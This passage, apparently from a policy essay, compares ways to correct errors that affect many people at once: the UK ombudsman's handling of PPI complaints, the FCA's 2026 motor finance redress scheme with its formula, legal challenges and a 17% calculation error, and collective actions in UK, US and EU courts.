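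The committee had a point, since a customer owed £2,000 could pay £500 of it for help with a free service. But a customer who paid a quarter of her compensation still did better than one who never learned she could claim. The companies were less useful for discovering errors. One sent the ombudsman 2,000 cases a week, with generic, poor-quality files, until 30,000 were open, and then agreed to withdraw half. Large numbers of identical complaints are a sign of advertising and contain little information about what went wrong in each sale.

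Nobody knows how many people with a valid claim never made one. The number can't be found by subtracting 32.4 million complaints from 45 million policies, because some complainants had held several policies or none, others complained twice, and some policies were suitable. The National Audit Office found that many customers did not know they had a claim or that redress was available. The ombudsman's research found that others thought complaining would achieve nothing or be too stressful. In 2014–15, 80% of people surveyed had some awareness of the ombudsman, but only 24% could name it unprompted.

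Firms contacted some customers who had not complained. CLMR's *Financial Services Authority publishes guidance consultation to help firms provide redress* describes draft guidance on these letters, which were supposed to explain why the customer might have a claim, how to respond and by when. Customers still had to reply. Poor records caused further losses. In some periods, when a bank and a customer disagreed about whether a policy had existed, the ombudsman sided with the customer in as many as 20% of cases. Customers who accepted the bank's denial would have received nothing.

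### For and against the ombudsman

Defenders of the ombudsman can point out that ordinary people could use it without a lawyer. Almost 80% of PPI customers surveyed over three years agreed that it offered a good way to resolve disputes, and Thomas found no PPI case in which a dissatisfied customer went on to court. A consumer representative told Thomas that the ombudsman had been slow at first but had recognised the scale of the harm before anyone else. It can detect such harm because it sees complaints about many firms, including small numbers of similar cases that each firm would take for isolated mistakes.

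The ombudsman service was also cheap compared with the sums at stake. Running it cost £240m in 2014–15, including its work on other products. Independent reviewers, one alternative, cost nine firms £300m for a single redress scheme covering interest rate products.

The delays were long, however. In 2012–13 the ombudsman received nearly four times as many PPI cases as it closed, and in November 2015 about 39,300 people had been waiting more than two years. It closed 389,730 PPI cases in 2013–14, its busiest year up to then. At that rate it would have needed about 115 years to review 45 million policies. Hiring more caseworkers would have shortened the queue, but reviewing every sale this way was never realistic.

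A more basic weakness is that the ombudsman helps only people who come forward. With PPI, the number who did so depended heavily on publicity, claims firms and deadlines. This is a serious drawback for automated refusals, which leave no premium on a bank statement for a claims company to look for.

Critics in government and industry also complain that the ombudsman acts as a second regulator. A Treasury minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that in a "small but significant minority of cases" its decisions in effect set minimum standards for firms (Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]*). Firms object to following standards that the FCA has not consulted on, which is reasonable when an ombudsman takes a new view of a common practice. But read-across depends on decisions having some influence beyond the person who complained. If the government removes that influence,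 each person with the same problem will need a separate decision unless the FCA steps in.

### The 2026 reforms

The ombudsman can make some of the changes under its own powers. The rest depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which was at committee stage in the House of Commons in late November 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page.

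Under the new registration stage, the Financial Ombudsman Service will check that a complaint is within its remit and ready for investigation before passing it on. Pilots began with fraud and scam cases in October, and the service plans a wider rollout in 2027, after consulting on fees. Its *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. When important information arrives late, a first assessment takes over three weeks longer on average, and more than 20% of cases move back from investigation to an earlier stage.

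Collecting the same facts from everyone at the start could make a shared error easier to spot. But about a quarter of people in a YouGov survey said that earlier requests for information could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. The survey measured only what people expect to do, and the ombudsman says it will not demand more evidence than before. Even so, someone refused by software may have almost nothing to send, because the lender holds the inputs and the reasons. More than 10% of the 225,000-plus cases resolved in 2024–25 had already ended with the customer withdrawing or giving up before a first assessment. Registration will help the ombudsman find shared errors only if it also studies the complaints that don't complete registration.

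New grounds for dismissing complaints took effect on 1 October 2026. One lets the ombudsman dismiss a complaint if the customer has suffered no financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). This is a sensible way to save caseworkers' time, but a mistake that did one customer no harm can be the first evidence of a fault that harms others. If a lender wrongly rejects an applicant, that person may get the same loan elsewhere the next day, while the next hundred people it wrongly rejects may not. The ground is discretionary, so the ombudsman could still investigate or at least log the fault.

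The Bill's narrower fairness test is probably the biggest threat to discovery. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' summary, *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27*, the ombudsman could uphold a complaint covered by an FCA rule only if the firm had broken that rule. The general fairness test would remain where no rule applied. The government wants firms to be able to rely on the regulator's rules, and says the ombudsman will still examine each customer's circumstances to decide whether the firm complied.

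Critics doubt that following the rules always produces a fair result. CfRC's *The financial services bill don't let irresponsible lenders off the hook* describes a review of 250 ombudsman decisions on credit cards for people with poor credit records. The ombudsman had upheld about a third of the complaints, many of them against lenders that had followed the required processes. Similarly, a lender could test and document its software as the rules require and still misread part-time workers' income.

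Broad FCA rules, such as the Consumer Duty to deliver good outcomes for customers, might catch this, but much will depend on how ministers use a planned power to exclude particular rules from the new test or treat them differently. The narrower test could also make systemic problems harder to spot. In 2008 the ombudsman's board suspected one partly because the ombudsman was upholding so many PPI complaints. If the new test leads it to reject complaints about unfair outcomes, the uphold rate will fall without any improvement in how firms treat people.

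The ten-year limit would run from the act or omission, regardless of when the customer found out. The government argues that old cases are hard to settle because records are missing. It also plans to let the FCA make exceptions, probably for long-term products such as pensions. In Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, Lord Sikka objects that the limit would let banks escape liability.

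PPI supports the objection. Under a ten-year limit with no exception, someone who bought a policy in January 2001 would have lost access to the ombudsman in January 2011, three months before the High Court ruling. By the August 2019 deadline, the limit would have excluded every sale from before August 2009, and so most of the scandal. The limit may matter less for automated decisions, since a firm that deletes its decision records after three years has already made an older error very hard to prove.

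The Bill would also help by requiring the ombudsman to refer to the FCA any issue that might affect many customers or firms. The FCA would have to assess it and reply within 30 days. Customers and firms could ask for a referral, though the ombudsman would decide whether to make one. In 2008 the ombudsman had to rely on a letter inviting the FSA to act.

The new duty would make it harder for a regulator to leave such a warning unanswered, but the FCA could at first reply only that it is still investigating. It could also pause complaints while it considers whether the problem is a mass redress event, its term for a failing that may overwhelm ordinary complaint handling. A pause would avoid thousands of inconsistent decisions if the FCA then ordered redress, but otherwise customers would have waited for nothing, much as they did during the banks' court case.

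## The case for redress ordered by a regulator, tested on UK car finance

In 2008, when the ombudsman's board wrote to the financial regulator about PPI, the regulator could set up a scheme ordering lenders to review their old sales only if the Treasury authorised it with Parliament's approval. A 2010 Act gave the regulator this power directly, in section 404 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The FCA can use it to make every firm in a market search its records, work out whom it wronged and pay them, including people who never complained. Its scheme for car loans dates from March 2026 and covers 12.1 million agreements. Payments have not begun, because three lenders and a consumer group are challenging the rules.

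### What section 404 allows

The FCA can order a redress scheme if it appears that firms may have widely or regularly broken requirements, and that consumers have suffered, or may suffer, losses for which a court would give a remedy. It must also consider a scheme desirable, given the other ways consumers could get redress. The scheme can require each firm to investigate whether it broke the requirements, decide whether this caused loss, and calculate and pay any redress due.

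The FCA can write detailed rules for each of these steps. It may list conduct as a failure only if a court has treated it as one or would do so. It has more freedom over payment. It must take people's losses into account and then choose the kind of redress it considers "just", which may be a remedy that no court could award. The FCA's *Respondent's Grounds of Response* (2026), its defence against the current challenges, relies heavily on this freedom.

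Once a redress scheme's rules exist, a claim that was still in time cannot expire while the firm reviews its files. Customers can still sue, but if they go to the ombudsman about something the scheme covers, the ombudsman must apply the scheme's rules instead of its general test of fairness.

Parts of this would suit automated decisions. The Act's definition of a consumer could cover an applicant whom a lender's software turned away, because it includes people who "may have contemplated using" a financial service, as Mercedes-Benz Financial Services (2026) sets out in its challenge. The need for a breach is more of an obstacle, since faulty software may not break any rule. A refused applicant may also struggle to show a loss that a court would recognise.

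The Court of Appeal has also described section 404 as a power to deal with failures by several firms. A fault in a model that many lenders rent would fit that description. For a fault in one bank's own software, the FCA would probably have to use its separate power to impose requirements on a single firm. Neither power applies to employers or benefits agencies.

In March 2026 the FCA published criteria for recognising a mass redress event. The Financial Services and Markets Bill would simplify the section 404 threshold and let the FCA pause complaints. Depending on its wording, a simpler threshold could remove some of the arguments lenders are now making about car loans.

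The FCA's case for a car finance scheme is that customers in similar situations should get similar results, quickly and at reasonable cost. If each customer had to complain, two people with the same loan terms could get different answers from different lenders or county court judges. The FCA estimates that dealing with complaints would cost over £6bn more without a scheme, or roughly £500 for every eligible agreement. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026), a briefing for analysts, attributes £1.3bn of this to agreements from before April 2014.

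These are the regulator's own forecasts of events that will happen only if its scheme fails. A large saving is still plausible, because lenders can look up the interest rate and commission on each loan, as they could for the Plevin claims.

### From the first loans to the final rules

People who buy a car on credit often arrange the loan through the dealer, who receives commission from the lender. Under a *discretionary commission arrangement*, the dealer could choose the customer's interest rate and earned more commission if it was higher. About 61% of motor finance agreements between April 2007 and January 2021 included one of these arrangements. A customer might know the rate on the contract but not that the dealer could have offered a lower one.

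The scheme goes back to 6 April 2007 because on that day courts gained the power to correct an "unfair relationship" between a lender and a borrower. The Office of Fair Trading regulated these loans until April 2014, when the FCA took over.

The FCA announced a review of the market in April 2017. In March 2019, it published an estimate that one common type of commission could add about £1,100 in interest to a four-year loan of £10,000 (quoted in Consumer Voice's *Statement of Facts and Grounds*, 2026). It banned discretionary commission from January 2021. The FCA had found the fault by examining how the market worked, which suggests that regulators can find errors that customers cannot see.

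But the ban protected only future borrowers. For past loans, the FCA asked firms to deal with any harm they identified. Firms had closed 30,000 complaints about commission by June 2023, and rejected 99% of the complaints they received.

The ombudsman broke the deadlock in January 2024 by publishing two decisions in customers' favour. The next day the FCA announced a review of past loans and paused firms' deadlines for answering complaints about discretionary commission. The regulator examined records from eleven lenders with about two-thirds of the market. One lender, Clydesdale Financial Services, challenged the ombudsman's decision against it in the High Court and lost that December.

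In August 2025 the Supreme Court decided three joined appeals about car loans. It ruled that the dealers did not owe their customers a special duty of loyalty. Such a duty could have made lenders liable on a far larger scale. But it found that one borrower, Mr Johnson, had an unfair relationship with his lender. The commission the lender paid the dealer was 55% of the total charge for his credit, and nobody had told him that the dealer had to offer his business to that lender first. The Court ordered the lender to pay him the amount of the commission, with interest.

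The judgment left much for the FCA to decide. The Court stressed that unfairness depends on the facts of each case, and Mr Johnson's dealer had not used its discretion to raise his interest rate. Two days after the judgment, the FCA said it would consult on a scheme. It published proposals in October, received more than 1,000 responses and issued final rules on 30 March 2026.

That was quick after the judgment, but it came seven years after the FCA's 2019 findings. A section 404 scheme may be faster than millions of separate complaints, but a regulator has to be willing to start one, and the FCA wanted the courts to settle the law first.

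### Who qualifies and who gets a letter

The scheme considers loans agreed between 6 April 2007 and 1 November 2024 on which the lender owed the dealer or another broker commission. To qualify, the customer must not have received adequate information about at least one of the following:

- a discretionary commission arrangement;
- a high commission, meaning at least 39% of the total cost of credit and 10% of the loan;
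- a contract that gave the lender exclusivity or first refusal, unless the lender can prove that its link with the manufacturer and dealer was visible.

Lenders must presume that they did not disclose an arrangement unless documents show otherwise. They must then generally presume that the relationship was unfair and caused a loss. Missing paperwork therefore counts against the lender, much as Stewart would count missing logs against deployers.

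The scheme excludes interest-free loans and loans with commission of £150 or less (£120 before April 2014). A discretionary arrangement does not count if the dealer chose the lowest available rate. The FCA also excluded loans larger than 99.5% of others in the same year because it considered them unsuitable for a mass scheme.

Lenders must contact everyone who has complained. They must write to other customers only if those customers may be due money or their claims are out of time. These customers then have six months to reply and join the scheme. The FCA dropped an earlier plan for lenders to write to all customers, which helped cut expected administrative costs by more than 40%.

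This arrangement has two weaknesses. A lender that has found the loan and knows it probably owes the customer money still keeps that money if she doesn't answer its letter. And if the lender's search wrongly marks a loan as ineligible, a customer who has not complained gets no letter to prompt her to question the result, though she can still complain until 31 August 2027.

The FCA estimates that 12.1 million agreements qualify for redress averaging £829, or about £10bn in total. It expects 75% of eligible consumers to take part, so lenders would pay about £7.5bn and keep the remaining £2.5bn. Administration would cost another £1.6bn, bringing the total cost to £9.1bn.

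Every ten percentage points of uptake is therefore worth about £1bn. The consultation had assumed 85% uptake. City AM's *FCA orders lenders to pay £11bn in motor finance compensation* reported that this figure came from participation in earlier schemes and from research in which 14% of past and current customers did not intend to claim.

The change in uptake also obscures how much the FCA narrowed the scheme. The FCA announced that eligible agreements had fallen from 14.2 million to 12.1 million, and payments from £8.2bn to £7.5bn. But it had also refined its estimates. Under the new method, the original proposals would have covered 16.8 million agreements and paid £9.3bn at 75% uptake. On a like-for-like basis, the final rules therefore removed 4.7 million agreements and £1.8bn in payments.

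### How the formula works

About 90,000 customers whose cases closely resemble Mr Johnson's will get back the whole commission, with interest. Their commission must be at least 50% of the cost of credit and 22.5% of the loan, and their agreement must have involved an undisclosed discretionary arrangement or contractual tie. Other eligible customers will get what the FCA calls the hybrid remedy, the average of the commission and an estimated loss, plus interest and subject to caps.

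Suppose a woman borrowed £14,000 in 2018 at an annual percentage rate (APR) of 10% and repaid it in equal monthly instalments over four years. For loans since April 2014, the lender must recalculate her payments at an APR 17% lower. In its court filing, the FCA describes this as a cut of 17 percentage points, but its multiplier of 0.83 makes the cut proportional. Her rate would therefore fall from 10% to 8.3%, and her estimated loss is the £500 or so she would have saved at that rate.

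If the commission on her loan was £800, the average of £800 and £500 is £650. Her redress cannot exceed 90% of the commission, which is £720, so she receives the full £650 before interest.

The formula gives the average of the commission and the estimated loss, up to 90% of the commission. The cap takes effect when the estimated loss is more than 80% of the commission, which in her case is £640. She would receive £720 if her estimated loss were £1,000, and £450 if it were £100. People can therefore receive more or less than the loss estimated using the FCA's own method.

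Two further caps relate to what the customer paid for credit, and one of them leaves her to pay what the cheapest 5% of borrowers would have paid. All the caps together reduce redress in about one in three hybrid cases. Holders of roughly 64,000 agreements get nothing because their rates were already in that cheapest 5%.

The average is a compromise because the law is uncertain. When it consulted, the FCA thought courts were likely to award the full commission in cases like Mr Johnson's, but found other cases hard to predict. Averaging gives some weight to the commission, which the Supreme Court used, and some to the loss, which the Act requires the FCA to consider.

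Interest matters a lot on old loans. The scheme pays simple interest at the Bank of England's base rate plus 1%, with a minimum of 3% in any year. Over ten years, 3% adds £195 to a payment of £650. At 8%, the rate the ombudsman often used for PPI, interest would add £520. The FCA had proposed letting customers prove that being without the money had cost them more, but it removed this option to keep the scheme simple. It acknowledged that vulnerable customers might be the most likely to lose out.

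### Where the 17% and 21% come from

The 17% adjustment comes from comparing loans with discretionary commission to loans with a flat fee. The consultation used about 230,000 agreements from January 2019 to January 2021. After critics said this period was too short, the FCA added data going back to 2017 and again got 17%. It applies this figure to eligible loans from April 2014 to November 2024, including several years outside the sample. For simplicity, it also applies the figure to loans that had only a high commission or a contractual tie, although the comparison did not measure the effect of either.

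Consumer Voice argues that the extra data were thin. Its expert found that the 2017 data included few complete records, that the FCA had filled some gaps for 2018 with information from later loans, and that one additional lender had volunteered its data. That lender could have seen the earlier analysis and known which data would lower the estimate, although this shows only that it had an incentive, not that it acted on it.

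The FCA's own yearly estimates, which range from 24.2% in 2017 to 11.1% in 2020, are a bigger problem for it. On the £14,000 loan, the 2017 figure would give an estimated loss of about £710, and the 2020 figure about £325. But redress would vary much less, from £720 with the 2017 figure, where the cap applies, to about £560 with the 2020 figure. Half of the formula depends on the commission, which lenders can usually take from their records, so an error in the estimated loss changes redress less than it would in a scheme that paid the loss alone.

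For loans before April 2014, the FCA set the adjustment at 21%, roughly the midpoint between 17% and 26% (exactly 21.5%), rather than estimating it statistically. Firms told the FCA that they had limited data from that period. The evidence it did have suggested that the more harmful types of discretionary commission were more common then and that the gap in interest rates was larger, so 17% would probably be too low. The FCA took 26% as an upper limit because at that level the hybrid remedy would on average equal the full commission.

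The difference between 17% and 21% adds an average of £31 to redress for these older loans. The FCA argues that collecting more data would have delayed payment without necessarily improving the estimate. This argument is reasonable for a scheme designed in a few months, but less so for a regulator that had been investigating the market since 2017 and could demand information. Consumer Voice says the FCA apparently did not try to obtain the older records.

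### The legal challenges

Volkswagen Financial Services, Mercedes-Benz Financial Services and CA Auto Finance, part of the French bank Crédit Agricole, want the Upper Tribunal to strike down the rules as unlawful. Consumer Voice wants it to quash the rules on redress so that the FCA has to reconsider them. The FCA stresses that it is under attack for being both too generous and too mean. Both criticisms can be right, because a formula can be unfair to lenders in some cases and to borrowers in others, as the examples of £450 and £720 show.

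The lenders argue that the FCA had no power to include loans from before April 2014. Volkswagen Financial Services' *Grounds of Review of Rules Establishing Consumer Redress Schemes* (2026) argues that earlier borrowers were not "consumers" in the sense section 404 requires, because making such loans became a "regulated activity" under the Act only on that date. Mercedes-Benz cites 2010 guidance from the FCA's predecessor that a scheme could not cover services from before the regulator became responsible for them.

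The FCA maintains that it has the power, but it made two schemes, split at 1 April 2014, so that losing this argument need not delay payments on later loans. This may be the lenders' strongest argument, because it concerns the meaning of a statute, which leaves the tribunal less room to defer to the regulator's judgement.

Volkswagen also objects to presuming loss. It argues that the fair comparison is with what would have happened if the dealer had disclosed the commission. Some customers would have signed anyway, and some dealers may have used their commission to lower the price of the car. Lenders cannot rebut the presumption in cases of discretionary commission. The FCA replies that a court can find a relationship unfair without proof of what disclosure would have changed, and that Mr Johnson did not have to show that he would have refused the loan.

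Volkswagen adds that the 17% figure compares different types of loan, because lenders used discretionary commissions for some types and flat commissions for others. Mercedes-Benz complains that the FCA treated lenders owned by carmakers in much the same way as other lenders. In its later reply to the FCA, quoted in City AM's *FCA ‘worked backwards’ to justify motor finance redress, say lenders*, it accused the regulator of deciding the commissions were harmful and then "working backwards" to justify that view.

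Mercedes-Benz separately disputes how the scheme treats time limits. A borrower normally has six years from the end of the loan to claim, but that period stops running if the lender deliberately concealed a relevant fact. In court the borrower would have to prove concealment, whereas the scheme generally treats it as likely unless the lender can show clear disclosure. The FCA defends this approach by arguing that non-disclosure was widespread and that customers would struggle to gather the evidence themselves. Without this presumption, many of the borrowers from whom the commission was best hidden would be unable to prove concealment.

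Consumer Voice claims that the scheme will underpay customers by at least £4.6bn. Its calculation compares the scheme with the FCA's baseline case plus 8% interest, so part of the gap comes from the interest rate rather than the estimate of loss. Consumer Voice also says that the FCA should have considered repaying the full commission to more people, and that the FCA gave too much weight to the health of the car finance market. It notes that the FCA's seven guiding principles for the scheme included market integrity but not consumer protection.

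The FCA has tried to have this challenge dismissed. According to Car Dealer Magazine, the regulator alleges that Consumer Voice has not explained its funding or its relationship with its solicitors. The group says it has no commercial interest in the outcome. The tribunal may consider these issues when deciding whether Consumer Voice can bring the case, but they do not affect whether 17% is a good estimate.

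The FCA's general answer to all four challengers is that any formula for millions of people will give some too much and others too little. It argues that a more exact method could be slower and more confusing, and so pay out less money in the end. The tribunal will mostly consider whether the FCA acted lawfully and rationally, not whether a better formula was possible. Volkswagen argues that the tribunal must decide some points for itself, including whether a court would presume loss.

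### Suspension and early offers

In July 2026 the tribunal suspended parts of the scheme, on terms that the FCA had agreed with the challengers. Lenders do not have to calculate or pay redress until the case ends, but they must still identify relevant loans, collect data about them, and tell some complainants that they are owed nothing. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). The FCA expects payments to begin in 2027 if it wins and nobody appeals.

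The FCA has also told lenders to plan for it losing, which would mean no scheme and no pause on complaints, and the ombudsman is planning for a large increase in cases. Using one scheme for everyone therefore means that a single legal challenge can hold up every payment. A challenge to the scheme has delayed payment for all 12.1 million agreements, including those whose eligibility nobody seriously disputes, whereas a successful challenge to one ombudsman decision mainly affects similar complaints.

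The FCA has allowed lenders to make settlement offers in the meantime. An offer must be at least as high as the maximum redress under the scheme, and the customer must have at least a month to consider it. Acceptance is final, so the customer keeps the money if the tribunal later reduces redress but cannot ask for more if the tribunal increases it, or take the offer to the ombudsman. Barclays Partner Finance was the first lender the FCA named as planning to make such offers.

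In *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final*, Wraight (2026) reported an FCA survey of 590 people who had complained or were considering it. Of these, 89% wanted to receive an offer now, but only 61% would accept one in line with the scheme, which suggests that most wanted the choice but a sizeable minority might wait. The survey did not cover customers who had never thought of complaining, the group a regulator's scheme is supposed to help most.

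### A mistake in the 17%

On 26 November 2026 the FCA disclosed that it had put a small group of loan agreements in the wrong category when calculating the 17% adjustment. It provisionally estimated that correcting the error would move the figure by less than one percentage point, up or down. Redress would change by less than £10 per agreement on average, according to Wraight (2026) in *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors and asks Barclays to pause settlement*. The FCA apologised for the further uncertainty.

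If the correct figure were 17.5%, the estimated loss on the £14,000 loan would rise by about £15. The formula averages this loss with the commission, so the borrower's redress would rise by only about £7. Customers whose redress is already at the commission cap would receive no more.

Even £10 on every eligible agreement would total £121m. This is much less than the £1bn effect of a ten-point change in uptake, but still a lot of money to send to the wrong people. The 21% figure may also need to be reviewed, because the FCA used 17% as one end of the range when it chose a midpoint.

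A shared formula changes the kind of mistake people face. Suppose lenders make nine million payments, and a separate caseworker assesses each one. If the caseworkers' mistakes are independent and typically about £100, they largely cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by only about £300,000. If one formula is wrong by £10 in the same direction every time, the total is wrong by £90m. Each customer is much better off with the £10 error, but overpayments to some customers no longer offset underpayments to others.

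The smaller error is also much harder for a customer to notice. A borrower could check her commission, her interest rate and all the arithmetic and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in data about other people's loans. Few borrowers who suspected it would complain about £10, and any appeal would have used the same wrong number.

The litigation seems to have exposed the errors. Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) reports that the FCA found them while preparing its response to the legal challenges, nearly eight months after it published the final rules. By then the tribunal had delayed the hearing to allow expert evidence and to make the FCA disclose more about its calculations, according to Law360's *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027*. Two challengers were due to submit expert evidence on 27 November, the day after the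 FCA announced the errors. The disclosure order may have prompted the FCA to recheck its categories, but the timing alone does not prove it.

In either case, the parties who did the checking had enough money at stake to hire economists and lawyers. FStech's *Lenders accuse FCA of working backwards on £9.1bn redress scheme* reports that Mercedes-Benz alone has set aside up to £400m for redress. A scheme for people refused small loans or benefits might attract no such opponents. A regulator could get some of the same protection by having an independent team rebuild the calculation from the original data before the rules take effect. That would take weeks or months, but lenders and customers are now waiting anyway.

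The FCA can correct this mistake fairly easily because the suspension has stopped lenders from paying people under the scheme. It needs to revise one percentage, which lenders can then enter into their systems. Early settlements are harder to correct. The FCA asked Barclays to pause its offers while it works out the consequences, but a customer who has already accepted one has closed her claim. If the correct adjustment turns out to be higher than 17%, the settlement terms give her no right to the difference.

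## The case for collective actions in court

A regulator can correct a shared error only if it has the power to act and decides to use it, and the FCA took years to act on car loans. In a collective action, one person or organisation sues for everyone with a similar claim, without needing a regulator's agreement. Three American collective actions concern software that allegedly screened out job applicants, cut off nursing care or marked down tenants. By December 2026, only the tenants' case had produced any money.

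### From one claimant to a class

The person who sues for the group is the *representative*. In the United States this is usually someone who claims the defendant harmed them, while in Britain it is often a well-known consumer advocate. Walter Merricks, who represented 46 million people against Mastercard, was a former chief ombudsman of the Financial Ombudsman Service.

The representative asks the court to *certify* the group, which means deciding that its members' claims are similar enough to try together. Under the American federal rules, the group must be too large for an ordinary joint lawsuit and share at least one question of law or fact. The representative's own claim must be typical, and the representative and lawyers must be fit to protect the rest of the group. If the group wants money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones. In cases about software, the parties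 argue mostly about this last requirement.

An *opt-out* action covers everyone in the defined group unless they decline, while an *opt-in* action covers only those who ask to join. The choice greatly affects how many people take part. When the consumer organisation Which? sued over price-fixed football shirts in 2007 under an opt-in rule, only about 130 people joined at first. Parliament later allowed opt-out actions, but only for breaches of competition law. A British borrower refused a loan because of faulty software would therefore need a different procedure.

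Collective actions cost millions before they produce anything. American lawyers usually work for a share of whatever the class wins, and each side pays its own costs. In England the loser generally pays both sides' costs, so a representative needs insurance and a *litigation funder*, an investor who pays the bills in return for part of the proceeds. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court's *PACCAR* ruling made many funding agreements unenforceable because they gave the funder a percentage of the damages. Funders switched to taking a multiple of what they had spent, which the Court of Appeal accepted in 2025. Under either arrangement, funders have little reason to back a claim unless the total at stake is large.

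Each side must disclose relevant documents to the other, and most cases that get this far settle. A judge has to approve the settlement, because nearly everyone it binds took no part in the case and the lawyers who negotiated it have their own fees at stake. People may receive the money automatically if the defendant knows whom to pay and how much. Otherwise they must apply for it, and any unclaimed money goes to charity or back to the defendant, depending on the settlement's terms.

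### Why sue together

Collective actions are most useful for losses too small to justify an individual lawsuit. The American judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004 that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". A company that takes $30 from each of a million people gains $30m, and it has a fair chance of keeping the money if there is no collective action or active regulator. Collective actions are also useful for larger losses that are hard to prove. A rejected job applicant would need an expert to analyse thousands of other applications, which could cost more than the job paid in a year.

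Courts can also force a defendant to hand over evidence that it would not give a complainant. Showing that software treats a group badly requires data about the group. An ombudsman can ask a firm for one customer's file, but claimants in a collective action can ask for the design documents, the staff training materials and the results for everyone.

Claimants can sue when a regulator is slow or unwilling to act or has dropped the matter, and they can sue the government itself, as they did in the class action over Australia's Robodebt welfare debts. But they often depend on someone else to discover the wrong. Merricks relied on a European Commission decision that Mastercard had broken competition law. The leading British data protection case, *Lloyd v Google*, concerned tracking for which an American regulator had already fined Google $22.5m.

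### Three British lessons about money

Richard Lloyd, a former director of Which?, sued Google for secretly tracking about four million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012. He asked for the same sum for each user and suggested £750, which would have cost Google around £3bn. He did not try to show what had happened to any particular user, because four million separate inquiries would have made the case impossible.

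The Supreme Court rejected Lloyd's claim in 2021. Under the data protection law then in force, people could get compensation for financial damage or distress, but not for a breach alone. The claim also had to fit the least affected member of the group, who might have visited one website and lost nothing worth compensating. The Court suggested using a representative action to establish that Google broke the law, after which individuals could claim their own damages. But the first stage would produce no money, so few funders would pay for it.

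This is a serious problem for claims about automated decisions, because some of the people whom software wrongly refuses will have lost nothing. A claim seeking the same amount for each person would fail if the court judged it by the position of those who lost nothing, even if others had lost a house.

Competition law avoids the problem by letting the Competition Appeal Tribunal award *aggregate damages*, one sum for the whole group, without working out what each member lost. Merricks relied on this power to claim £14bn, arguing that Mastercard's unlawful card fees had raised shop prices between 1992 and 2008. The tribunal at first refused to certify the case, partly because it saw no practical way to match payments to individual losses. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that this was no reason to refuse, and that difficulty in estimating the total should not deny people a trial, since courts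 regularly make rough estimates in individual claims.

Merricks won the procedural argument but then lost important rulings on whether the fees at issue had caused British prices to rise. He settled for £200m, just over £4 for each member of the class. Innsworth, the funder, thought this far too low and opposed the deal. The tribunal approved it in 2025, reserving £100m for class members and giving Innsworth about £68m, one and a half times its costs. If about 5% of the class applied, each would get roughly £45. Innsworth then challenged the approval in the High Court. A funder that wants a larger return can help prevent a settlement that is too low, but it can also keep a weak case going, and the class members had no practical way of telling which Innsworth was doing.

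In the rail fares case, passengers claimed very little of the money available under a settlement. Justin Gutmann, a consumer campaigner, alleged that train companies had not made a cheaper ticket readily available to people who already held a London Travelcard. One operator, Stagecoach South Western Trains, agreed in 2024 to pay up to £25m. Passengers claimed £216,485, less than 1% of the maximum and a small fraction of what the litigation had cost. By comparison, the FCA expects 75% uptake of compensation in car finance.

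A settlement over an automated decision could reach far more people than one over train fares, provided the defendant kept the records and the judge insisted on direct payment where possible. A lender or insurer usually has names, addresses and a record of each decision. A train company often doesn't know who bought a ticket years ago, and few passengers keep a receipt for a small overpayment.

### Common proof in American courts

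In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women accused the retailer of discrimination in pay and promotion. They had statistics showing gaps between men and women, and about 120 personal accounts. The US Supreme Court refused to let the case go ahead as a class action. It required a question with one answer for everyone, but Wal-Mart had left these decisions largely to thousands of local managers, who might have had different reasons for them. The Court also refused to let the claimants try a sample of cases and apply the average result to the rest, because Wal-Mart was entitled to defend each decision.

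*Dukes* is a smaller obstacle to class actions over software than to class actions over managers' decisions. The Court accepted that a class could challenge a biased testing procedure that an employer used on all its applicants. Software that scores every applicant looks much more like such a test than like a manager's discretion.

*Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) made it easier for claimants to use statistics. Workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded this time, so an expert timed 744 video observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day for two departments and about 21 for another. The Supreme Court upheld a jury award of about $2.9m for more than 3,000 workers. It reasoned that each worker could have used the same averages in an individual lawsuit because Tyson had not kept records.

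This could help people challenge a firm that has deleted its decision records. But the Court relied on an older rule about employers' duty to record working time, and a judge might not extend it to a bank or a software supplier. The workers in each department also did similar jobs, whereas borrowers differ in ways that matter to the decision, so an average refusal rate would be much weaker evidence about an individual borrower.

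A third ruling limits who can collect damages, even when the same error clearly affected the whole class. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's software had compared only first and last names with a government list of terrorists and criminals, and marked innocent people as possible matches. The Supreme Court allowed damages for inaccurate reports only to the 1,853 of 8,185 class members whose reports had gone to a third party. The others, about three-quarters of the class, could not recover in federal court because the Court considered that they had suffered no concrete harm.

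### The European version

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved bodies such as consumer associations bring collective actions. They can seek an order stopping an unlawful practice, redress for the people affected, or both. They don't have to identify individual victims or prove that anyone lost money to get the order. This suits a hidden software fault, since a consumer association could have the system corrected before anyone works out who is owed what.

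Each member state chooses between opt-in and opt-out for redress, although people who live in another country must opt in. The Netherlands generally uses opt-out for its own residents. Germany uses opt-in but lets consumers register until three weeks after the hearing ends, when they have a much better idea of whether the case is worth joining. National courts must be able to order a defendant to disclose evidence, but these orders are usually narrower than American discovery.

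The Directive covers breaches of the GDPR and, since the AI Act amended it, breaches of that Act too. A consumer association could therefore sue over unlawful automated credit decisions and, once the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, over breaches of those duties. But the Directive protects only consumers, so job applicants and benefit claimants will usually need another route, although they are just as likely to face a shared error. Funding is also difficult, because the loser generally pays the other side's costs and courts must check that an outside funder doesn't control the case against consumers' interests.

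### Screening job applicants

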